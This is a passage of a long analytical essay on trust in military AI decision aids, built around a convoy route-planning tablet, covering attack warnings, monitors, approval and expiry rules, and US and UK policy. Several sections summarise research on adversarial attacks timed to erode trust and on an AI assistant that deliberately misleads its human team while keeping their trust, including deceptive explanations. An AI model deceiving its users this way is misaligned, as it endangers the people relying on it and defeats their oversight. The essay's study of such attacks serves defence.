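The notice lowered trust by a similar amount at both workloads. Among participants with little to do, those who got the notice then accepted half as many recommendations as those who did not. Busy participants who got it said they distrusted the aid but partly went back to relying on it. Daly suggests that they used the faster method to feel in control. Each group had only ten people, none of whom did this job for a living, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, a convoy commander under fire could easily go back to relying on a distrusted aid too.

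Fields tested a warning and got a very different result. In the first of two experiments, 56 operators from the Air Force's airborne warning aircraft (AWACS) controlled unmanned combat aircraft over a network. All of them received a message that an enemy had tried to attack the network. About ten seconds later, some of them saw a friendly aircraft that the network had labelled hostile. Twenty operators shot it down. Three became suspicious, asked the crew of a simulated AWACS aircraft to check, and learned that it was friendly.

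The twenty had some excuse, because they had learned in training that the sensors and the computer were 100% accurate, and they had permission to shoot at hostile aircraft without further checks. According to the message, defenders also believed they had "neutralized the threat". Some operators said afterwards that they had been too busy to call for a check or had forgotten that they could. They also lost points for each call.

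Fields concluded from this and a second experiment that attacks had no effect on trusting behaviour. But he sent the warning to every participant, including those with unaltered displays. He could therefore measure only what false labels added to the warning's effect, and the warning itself may have had an effect he couldn't detect.

The wording may also explain some of the difference between the two studies. Daly's briefing identified the recommendations as doubtful, and people used them less. Fields' message mentioned only the network, so operators had to infer that an aircraft's label might be false. The tasks and measures also differed, so confirming this explanation would require testing both kinds of message in one experiment.

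### Making a sound aid look unreliable

Daly created the doubt in his participants with a written briefing. He proposed that a perceived attack, "whether actual or not", could likewise lower an enemy's trust in his own systems and slow his decisions. Thompson, then a Marine Corps captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed a similar idea in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (2021). A soldier who distrusts an AI system will either stop using it or check it so closely that it no longer saves time, so creating distrust removes the system's advantage.

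Thompson argues that people's trust in an AI system depends partly on how well it works, but also on their feelings about it and what their group expects of them. An enemy could influence those feelings and expectations without touching the software, for example by spreading a story that the system led another battalion onto mines. Thompson calls the result "unjustified mistrust". His thesis is a theoretical analysis and doesn't test whether such an attack works.

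An enemy who can alter the aid's output can also choose when to do it. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in an experiment that the timing of attacks affects how much trust people lose. Trust and reliance fell especially sharply when the AI made a mistake on a question that people felt sure they could answer themselves. They also built a method that estimates a person's current trust and chooses when to attack. In their evaluations, it did more damage for the effort than simpler strategies.

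An enemy could use this technique against the convoy by corrupting the easy cases, such as by making the tablet show "threat" on the paved road inside the base, where everyone knows there are no mines. The false warning would hurt nobody, but the drivers would laugh at it and, the next week, ignore a correct warning about the culvert. The technique may work just as well on soldiers, though Lu and colleagues did not test it on them.

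Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe how this sort of damage can limit other attacks. Each obvious mistake shows users that the AI is unreliable, and once they stop relying on it, the attacker can no longer mislead them through it. An enemy who wants the commander to drive onto a mine must therefore avoid causing obvious mistakes, unlike one who wants her to stop using the tablet.

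On her usual road, the attacker gains far more from secretly controlling the aid than from a rumour that makes her abandon it. She loses about 49 units on a day when she follows an aid he controls, and 0.36 on a day when she abandons a sound one. But to control the aid secretly, he has to get into the network and stay hidden. He can spread a rumour without doing either, and it can reach every convoy in the province at once.

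### Misleading people without losing their trust

An enemy who secretly controlled a decision aid would want the commander to keep trusting it while it misled her. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), researchers teamed three people with an AI assistant to answer trivia questions. They didn't tell the people the assistant was working against them. It used a model of how the people's trust rose and fell to decide when to mislead them. The researchers tried one model based on earlier theories of trust and another learned from data about people's behaviour, and the assistant harmed the team with either one.

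The assistant succeeded partly because it lost little of the players' trust when it lied. The players' natural suspicion of AI protected them to some extent, but the researchers expect worse results where people over-rely on AI or don't learn the right answer immediately. After a detour, the convoy commander usually doesn't learn right away whether it was the right choice.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment in which more than 200 people received AI advice with explanations. The researchers had designed some of the explanations to make wrong answers convincing. Most participants based their decisions on the explanations, and the deceptive ones did not substantially reduce their trust. An aid that explains its "clear" report may therefore be more dangerous under enemy control than one that shows only that word. An intruder who controls the aid can also write its explanations,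 so the commander should not treat them as a second source.

Timing can help this kind of attacker as well. Fan and colleagues expect users to check less after an aid gets the first few tasks right, so they can then miss a large error. In their simulations, a few well-timed attacks could do more damage than frequent ones. The users were simulated too, and their trust changed according to rules the researchers wrote. The researchers also screened 9,275 papers on deceptive inputs to AI and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors. Their keyword search may have missed some, but there is little research to draw on.

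### Whether good security makes people careless

People who design secure networks hope that evidence of security will let soldiers trust their decision aids more. A common worry is that the same evidence will make soldiers stop checking. Both views predict that a commander who hears about good defences will check her aid's output less, but they disagree about whether the checks she drops would have found any problems.

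The prediction has little support. In his first experiment, Fields told some operators that the network's defenders were 90% effective and told others that they were 60% effective. He found no measurable difference in how readily the two groups called for a check, but the test was weak because many operators were too busy to call anyone.

In Fields's second experiment, 38 officers defended a simulated airspace with missiles. He introduced them to two people in the next room, one who would supposedly attack the network and one who would defend it. Both were acting, and the simulation followed a script. Some officers were told that the defender was 97% effective, and others were told 57%. Before firing at an aircraft, each officer rated his confidence in its identity from 1 to 5. Officers who were given the higher figure reported less confidence, the reverse of what Fields had predicted.

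A difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the defender's rating had no effect, so the evidence is weak. The officers also earned or lost points according to their stated confidence, and some may have treated their confidence ratings as bets. Fields suggests that a highly rated defender raised expectations that the system then failed to meet. Another possible explanation is that all the officers were warned of an attempted attack, and a warning deserves more attention when it comes from a defender who is usually right.

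Two other results suggest carelessness but don't establish it. The West Point cadets followed an adviser more often when told that it had been extensively tested, but that claim was about its accuracy, not its security. Gay's officers sometimes over-relied on the system after missed attacks, perhaps because the monitor's silence reassured them. But that experiment compared alerts with silence. It didn't compare officers who had a monitor with officers who had none.

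Some reduction in checking would be reasonable anyway. If a monitor that catches nine compromises in ten raises no alarm today, a 5% chance of compromise can fall below the commander's limit. If the monitor catches only half, the chance is still about 2.7%, almost four times that limit. The commander needs the monitor's measured miss rate, because knowing only that the network has a monitor doesn't help her distinguish these cases.

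An army could test whether security information makes its commanders careless by running an exercise with three randomly assigned groups. The first would have no monitor, the second would have a monitor but no information about it, and the third would have the monitor and know its miss rate. Testers would secretly alter some of the tablets, including some in ways the monitor misses. They would then count how often each group checked the road by other means and how many of its convoys reached a staged mine.

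### A warning that names what is affected

A useful warning to the commander might read: "Drone images since 02:00 may be false. 'Clear' reports withdrawn. Map and messages unaffected. Take the detour or send scouts. Next update at 06:00." She doesn't have to guess which of the tablet's answers depend on the drone, because the warning names the affected function. She also has a reason to keep using the map, which she might otherwise abandon along with the route advice.

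When staff don't know what an intruder has reached, they should say so and list the functions they have checked. Calling the unchecked functions "unaffected" would be a guess, and a user might risk her trucks by relying on it. The tablet's display also has to distinguish "no attack detected" from "monitor not running", because otherwise an intruder could make the tablet look safe by switching off the monitor.

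Daly suggested showing the system's reliability on the screen to keep the user aware that it is in doubt, but he did not test this. He also doesn't discuss the risk that an enemy who controls the tablet can control the status message on it. Headquarters should therefore send the warning by a second route that doesn't share the tablet's software or accounts, such as voice radio with a code that the commander can verify.

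### A fallback that people have practised

A warning is not much use unless the commander has another way to choose a route. Her fallback can be simple, such as taking the detour unless scouts have checked the direct road. She should decide on it before the attack, when she has time to work out how long the detour takes and whether the blood will last.

The fallback must also be easy enough to use under pressure. Daly's busy participants went back to one-click advice they distrusted when the alternative took three clicks. Some of Fields' operators forgot their fallback, the call to AWACS. Both results suggest the tablet should withdraw a doubtful "clear" instead of leaving it on the screen and asking the commander to ignore it. Daly also proposed adding staff when information is in doubt, so that nobody has to rely on bad advice for lack of time. For the convoy, this could mean a second officer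 who only plans the route.

Rehearsals should include real attacks the monitor catches, attacks it misses, and false alarms. If every alarm in training is correct, the first few false ones in service will surprise operators. Instructors should also avoid the scoring rule in Fields' experiment, which penalised operators for making the check that would have saved a friendly aircraft.

### When to start using the aid again

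The commander also needs to know what must happen before she uses the aid again. Without a stated condition, she will probably return to it when she gets busy, or leave it unused for months after the repair. Based on the convoy's numbers, the condition could be that the chance of compromise must fall below 0.7%.

In the earlier example, the chance that her tablet was compromised was about 8% after the alarm. Suppose engineers compare its software with a clean stored copy, using a check that detects nine in ten compromises and never flags a sound tablet. If the check finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.9%, which is still slightly too high. A second, equally good check, such as sending known drone images through the whole system, would lower it to about 0.09%, but only if it can detect compromises that the first check misses. Repeating the comparison with the same stored copy would add nothing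 if the enemy had altered that copy.

A run of safe trips is a poor substitute for these checks, because an intruder who wants to regain the commander's trust can leave the tablet alone for two weeks, and a compromised aid would then behave just like a sound one. If the checks find a compromise, engineers have to remove it and test the repaired aid before the condition can apply.

The drivers may not trust the tablet even after it is repaired. Daly cites earlier research in which people regained lost trust over time, and he asks what could speed this up, but none of these experiments shows what would. A unit could try showing its drivers the repaired aid on twenty staged roads, some of them mined, and letting them check each answer on the ground. This would give them some reason to believe the aid works besides an officer's word that the problem is gone.

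## Who approves reliance, and when approval lapses

Somebody has to sign off on the repaired tablet before it goes back into the trucks, as somebody did for the first version. In the US Army, several officials would probably sign, each for a different kind of risk. The convoy commander might still not know whether she is allowed to rely on a "clear" reading when deciding to send trucks down a road.

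### The American signatures

An authorising official accepts the security risk of running software on a military network. Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official for the NGC2 prototype, rated it very high risk. To save time, another command can accept an existing authorisation instead of repeating the work, a practice called reciprocity. But an aid that was secure on one network may have different users and data on another.

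The Army's test command issues a safety release before soldiers handle a new system in a test or training event. The release lists hazards and precautions. For a tablet, the hazards might include a battery that overheats or a screen that distracts the driver. The release could be correct even if nobody has measured how many ambushes the aid misses.

Operational testing comes closest to answering the commander's question, because ordinary soldiers use the system under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that oversees this testing, to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days and expected to save $300 million a year, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News article that draws on a GAO report. Staffing has since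 partly recovered.

The test policies have weaknesses too. GAO compared them with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early and repeatedly asking users for feedback. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for major programmes largely didn't.

Since 2021 the Pentagon has also had six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring after an aid enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anybody would keep monitoring their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the review's director pointed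 out that the tenets are only a memo. The division that helps teach them had filled three of its ten posts by February.

### Does Directive 3000.09 cover decision aids?

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it doesn't cover the convoy aid, which recommends roads and doesn't fire weapons.

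It is harder to tell whether the directive covers targeting aids. Software built into a weapon to help an operator find a target could count as a semi-autonomous function. Maven is less clearly covered, because it proposes targets to many units without being part of any one weapon. Even if the directive applies, its strictest scrutiny, the senior review, is for autonomous weapons, so an aid that leaves the choice of target to a person can probably avoid it.

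The current version took effect on 25 January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists no later one. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December.

A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American troops and their allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. According to his office, his six questions included how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

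### Britain's JSP 936

The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers the convoy aid because it applies to software that develops courses of action or plans logistics. Project staff rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks, which include physical harm. The rating determines who must approve that use, and some uses need a minister's approval.

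Each of the ministry's main organisations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. When developers hand an aid over for operational use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Engineers must also include the AI's particular safety and security risks in the wider system's safety case. A British safety case for the convoy aid would therefore have to cover both ordinary false "clear" reports and an enemy's attempts to cause them.

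The rating can understate the risk because it uses residual risk, the risk that remains if every control works as intended. Suppose the project team lists "the commander will notice fresh digging" as a control. The rating falls, and a less senior person may then approve the aid, although nobody has tested whether commanders notice fresh digging. An approver should ask for evidence that a control works before counting it.

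The directive also suggests that when software replaces a human route planner, the risk of failure should be no greater than it was with the human. The convoy aid meets this standard when failure is measured by total harm but not when it is measured by the number of ambushes, so the approver needs to choose the measure before seeing the results.

Once an aid is in service, staff must monitor its performance and surroundings. They must test both old and new behaviour after an update, and take the aid out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. An expert "should" check its output before an important or risky decision, which is weaker than the "must" that applies to monitoring. A project that can't meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. Version 1.1 of the rules, dated November 2024, leaves much of the practical guidance to a second part.

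### The January 2026 strategy and NSPM-11

American policy put more weight on speed in 2026. Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) listed network authorisations, testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes, but the requirements for a small aid such as the convoy tablet may be almost all internal rules, which the board can waive.

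Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release. Read literally, this is about how fast the Pentagon can install a model, so a unit could receive one within 30 days and still wait for test results before relying on it. But the AI office must also measure how much people use each system, and commanders who over-rely on an aid would raise its usage figures. Those figures, together with measures of mission impact, will largely decide which systems get money.

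In NSPM-11, Trump made assurance one of four pillars of policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. The defence secretary and intelligence chiefs had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk. The memorandum assigns both tasks to named officials, although Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office responsible for assurance. The 30-day target for new models, which they attribute to the memorandum, comes from Hegseth's January memo. They are right that NSPM-11 directs no money to the work.

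One clause requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help the convoy commander, because her approval for version 4 would mean little if a supplier could turn it into version 5 without notice.

### What delay costs, and what haste costs

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that waiting also leads to deaths. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described testing and authorisation barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

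The convoy's numbers partly support him. A sound aid prevents an average of 0.36 units of harm per convoy. If 100 convoys run every day and wait 90 days for the aid, the delay causes about 3,240 units of harm, about as much as 32 ambushes. No accident report would mention the delay, because the harm consists of crashes on the detour and blood supplies that arrived too late.

Use in the field also reveals faults that testers didn't think to look for. If 100 convoys a day met about 35 ambushes a week, a sound aid would miss about 3.5 of those ambushes, while an aid that misses half would miss about 17.5. Staff who collected every report would probably notice the difference within days.

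The people in those 17 or 18 convoys would have avoided the ambush by taking the detour. An aid this bad causes 1.62 units more harm per convoy than having no aid, over four times the harm a sound aid prevents. If an untested aid must be either sound or this bad, using it while waiting for results makes sense only if the chance that it is bad is below 18%.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste can also defeat its own purpose. Operators may defer too much to a model that writes fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. If nobody has worked out how the model fails, operators also learn to distrust and then bypass it. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so removing barriers was evidently not enough to deliver the demonstrations on time.

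Short tests would resolve much of this dispute. An aid that misses half of all ambushes has only a 3% chance of catching five staged ones in a row, and testers could stage five in a day. Staging twenty-nine might take a week. If the approval then goes unread for two months, Hegseth is right to attack that delay, because it makes nobody safer. But waiving the trials would save a week by removing the main protection against a very bad aid.

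A later Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons takes a more careful approach. According to a press release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They can give interim or time-limited approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable, and they don't repeat a weapons safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth has since issued a corrected version of what appears to be the same memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

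Interim approval would suit the convoy aid well. But officials must justify a refusal in writing, and the release mentions no such duty for an approval. If they have to explain only refusals, they will probably approve too much.

### Engineers or operators

The choice of tests depends on who defines "trustworthy". Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, expects engineers to emphasise laboratory tests and resistance to tampering, which could produce aids that are secure but brittle. He thinks lawyers and compliance officers would emphasise explanations and human approval, partly so that somebody can be blamed. He wants operators' trust to be decisive because they must rely on the aid in combat, and he thinks Congress should require an assessment of that trust before an AI system enters production or operational use.

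Operators notice problems that laboratories miss. Plummer gives the example of new radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field. A driver would find out on the first day that she can't read the tablet in sunlight.

Operators rarely see enough failures to judge an aid's miss rate, because most trips are safe even with a bad aid. If approval depended on their trust alone, a dangerous aid with a good display could pass.

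Plummer's own test questions suggest a compromise. He asks whether an aid works with a poor connection, reduces mental effort, fits in with other command-post systems and fails gracefully. Engineers and operators can test all of these together.

Drivers and testers can disagree about an aid. If drivers like an aid that missed several staged ambushes, the approver should refuse it. If an aid passes every trial but drivers won't use it, approving it helps nobody, and the developers should redesign it. Approval should therefore require both groups to agree.

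### Targeting faster than people can check

An approval may require a human decision without leaving anyone enough time to make one. Five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university were due to speak at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) in Washington on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

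Suppose a proper check of one target takes 20 minutes. A headquarters with ten officers, each working eight hours, could check 240 targets a day. Checking the 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran campaign would take 333 hours, or 42 officers working eight hours each. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has since raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a day, which would take more than 200 officers.

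Planners may have checked many targets before the war, which would reduce the work on the day. But the Minab strike is a reminder that an old check may describe a building that has since become a school. The approval for a targeting aid should limit how old a check can be and set a daily maximum based on how many people are available to make new checks. Targets beyond that maximum should wait.

The person's role may also change. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If software starts to initiate actions, it will no longer be a decision aid, and approval to rely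 on its advice should not carry over.

### An approval for the convoy aid

The existing signatures and the assurance case can support a separate approval of reliance. For the convoy aid, that approval could be a single page signed by a named officer with authority over the convoys, such as the brigade commander.

| Condition | What the approval would specify |
|---|---|
| Permitted task | Choosing between the direct route and the detour for truck convoys on the province's gravel roads, in clear air, with version 4 of the software |
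| Danger on the road | Intelligence staff currently estimate the base rate at 5% or less |
| Required checks | Drone images are less than six hours old, the attack monitor is running, and the commander has looked at the images herself |
| Trained users | Within the past six months, the commander has completed an exercise that included wrong advice |
| Security status | Security staff estimate the chance of compromise at less than 0.7%, and the estimate has a name and date |
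| Fallback | The detour, unless scouts have checked the direct route |
| Expiry | 30 days after the last successful set of staged trials |

The limits on base rate and chance of compromise have to be set together. An uncompromised aid remains useful up to a base rate of about 8.3%, and at a base rate of 5% the commander can tolerate a 0.7% chance of compromise. With a base rate of 8.3% and a 0.7% chance of compromise, the risk after a "clear" report would be 1.4%, well above her threshold, so the table stops at 5%. An approver who copied each limit from a separate report could easily miss that the combined risk is too high.

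The expiry date protects against changes that nobody has noticed. Suppose the enemy introduces a new type of mine about once every six months, at unpredictable times. The chance that one appears during a 30-day approval is about 15%, compared with 39% for a 90-day approval. In 30 days, testers could stage 29 ambushes with recently recovered mines, at about one a day. If they don't finish in time, the approval should lapse automatically.

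The tablet should enforce the expiry date itself, in case the commander has lost contact with headquarters. It would then withdraw "clear", as it does when its images are too old. She could still send her trucks down the direct route if the blood is urgent enough, but she would be acting on her own judgement, and the log should show that.

### Events that suspend it

Some changes should end the approval before its expiry date. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't cover the convoy aid, but the aid's approval could include a similar list.

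| Event | Immediate effect | What restores approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The unit keeps using version 4 | Version 5 passes the staged trials, including the old cases |
| New theatre | Approval does not carry over | Trials with local roads, weather and mines, and a new base rate |
| Suspected compromise | Staff withdraw "clear" reports and the convoy uses its fallback | Independent checks bring the chance of compromise below 0.7% |
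| Unexplained error | Staff save the logs and suspend every aid that shares the suspect part | Engineers reproduce the error, repair it and repeat the trials |

When version 5 is an urgent security repair, keeping version 4 leaves a known weakness open, but version 5 has no test results. The convoys can use the fallback while testers run the trials.

Engineers will also need to know exactly what changed. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record which AI models and versions they used to generate or test code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These rules cover how developers write software, so they don't replace the approval to rely on it.

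"Unexplained error" needs a careful definition, because a single missed ambush is within the error rate that the approver accepted. In a unit that runs one convoy a day, a sound aid would have only about a 1% chance of missing two or more ambushes in a month, so a second miss is a good reason to suspend it. But an aid that misses half of all ambushes would have only a 17% chance of reaching that limit in a month. A different kind of failure, such as a "clear" report for a mine in plain sight, should lead to suspension the first time it happens.

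Any convoy commander or security officer should be able to suspend the aid, because a mistaken suspension does little harm compared with a compromised aid, which can lead to the loss of a convoy. Only the approver should be able to restore it. The approver should also have the trials repeated by people who don't work for the supplier.

### Reporting incidents

A unit that loses one convoy can't tell whether its aid has got worse, but a hundred units together often can. Suppose headquarters suspends the aid when 100 daily convoys report ten missed ambushes in a week. If the convoys' risks are independent, the rule would have a 98% chance each week of suspending the aid that misses half of ambushes, and a 0.3% chance of suspending a sound one. Staff would still have to check whether the enemy had laid more mines, which would also increase misses.

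Each report should record the software version, what the screen showed, the age and source of the data, the commander's decision and what happened. Staff should save the tablet's logs before anyone restarts or updates it. They should also collect near misses, such as a mine that scouts found after a "clear" report, because engineers learn as much about the detector from a near miss as from an ambush.

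Reports must then reach other units quickly. Nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait about the false tracks seen in Jordan, and sailors on the Gettysburg didn't properly report their equipment faults. People may report even less if they expect an honest account to end their careers, so an army should separate the collection of technical facts from decisions about punishment.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" well, covering both malfunctions and attacks, from preparation through recovery. But the term appears only in the list of definitions, and the published text does not require anyone to report an incident, though classified rules may.

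Outsiders currently depend heavily on the press for information. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter from Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, who asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate two reported failures. One was the use of outdated data in the Minab strike. The other was an operation the military aborted, allegedly after false information from an AI entered an intelligence report. The senators relied on public reports, and the material they released doesn't establish what happened in either case.

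### Who answers for a death

Suppose the convoy commander meets every condition, the tablet shows "clear", and a mine kills two soldiers in the first truck. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The approver accepted about five ambushes in 1,000 days in exchange for fewer detours, and this may have been one of them. If the army punishes the commander, others will stop using the tablet. The approver has to answer for accepting that risk, and should be able to produce the evidence available at the time.

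Different facts would shift the responsibility. If the tablet had warned her that dust was outside its scope and she still followed a "clear" report in blowing dust, she would be responsible for that choice. If the tablet gave no warning and nobody had trained her, more of the responsibility would fall on the engineers and the approver. Security staff who suspected an intruder and told nobody would also be responsible, as would a supplier that hid a known fault.

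JSP 936 supports this division of responsibility. It makes clear that the operator is not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves, and it requires a statement of who is ultimately accountable in each agreed context of use. This statement helps investigators find the right people, but legal guilt would still depend on what each person knew and did.

The published American documents from 2026 provide less guidance. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy, but the clause doesn't address deaths that follow bad advice. Ordinary military law and the chain of command still apply. Hegseth's strategy also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". A supplier that can't forbid an unsuitable use has a good argument that the government should answer for it, though the supplier remains responsible for what it said about the system's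 errors.

Hegseth's memo gives the Barrier Removal Board authority to waive the requirement for staged trials, but it doesn't name anyone who would be accountable if the aid then missed a type of mine that those trials would have included. A waiver should record who granted it, what evidence they considered and when it expires.
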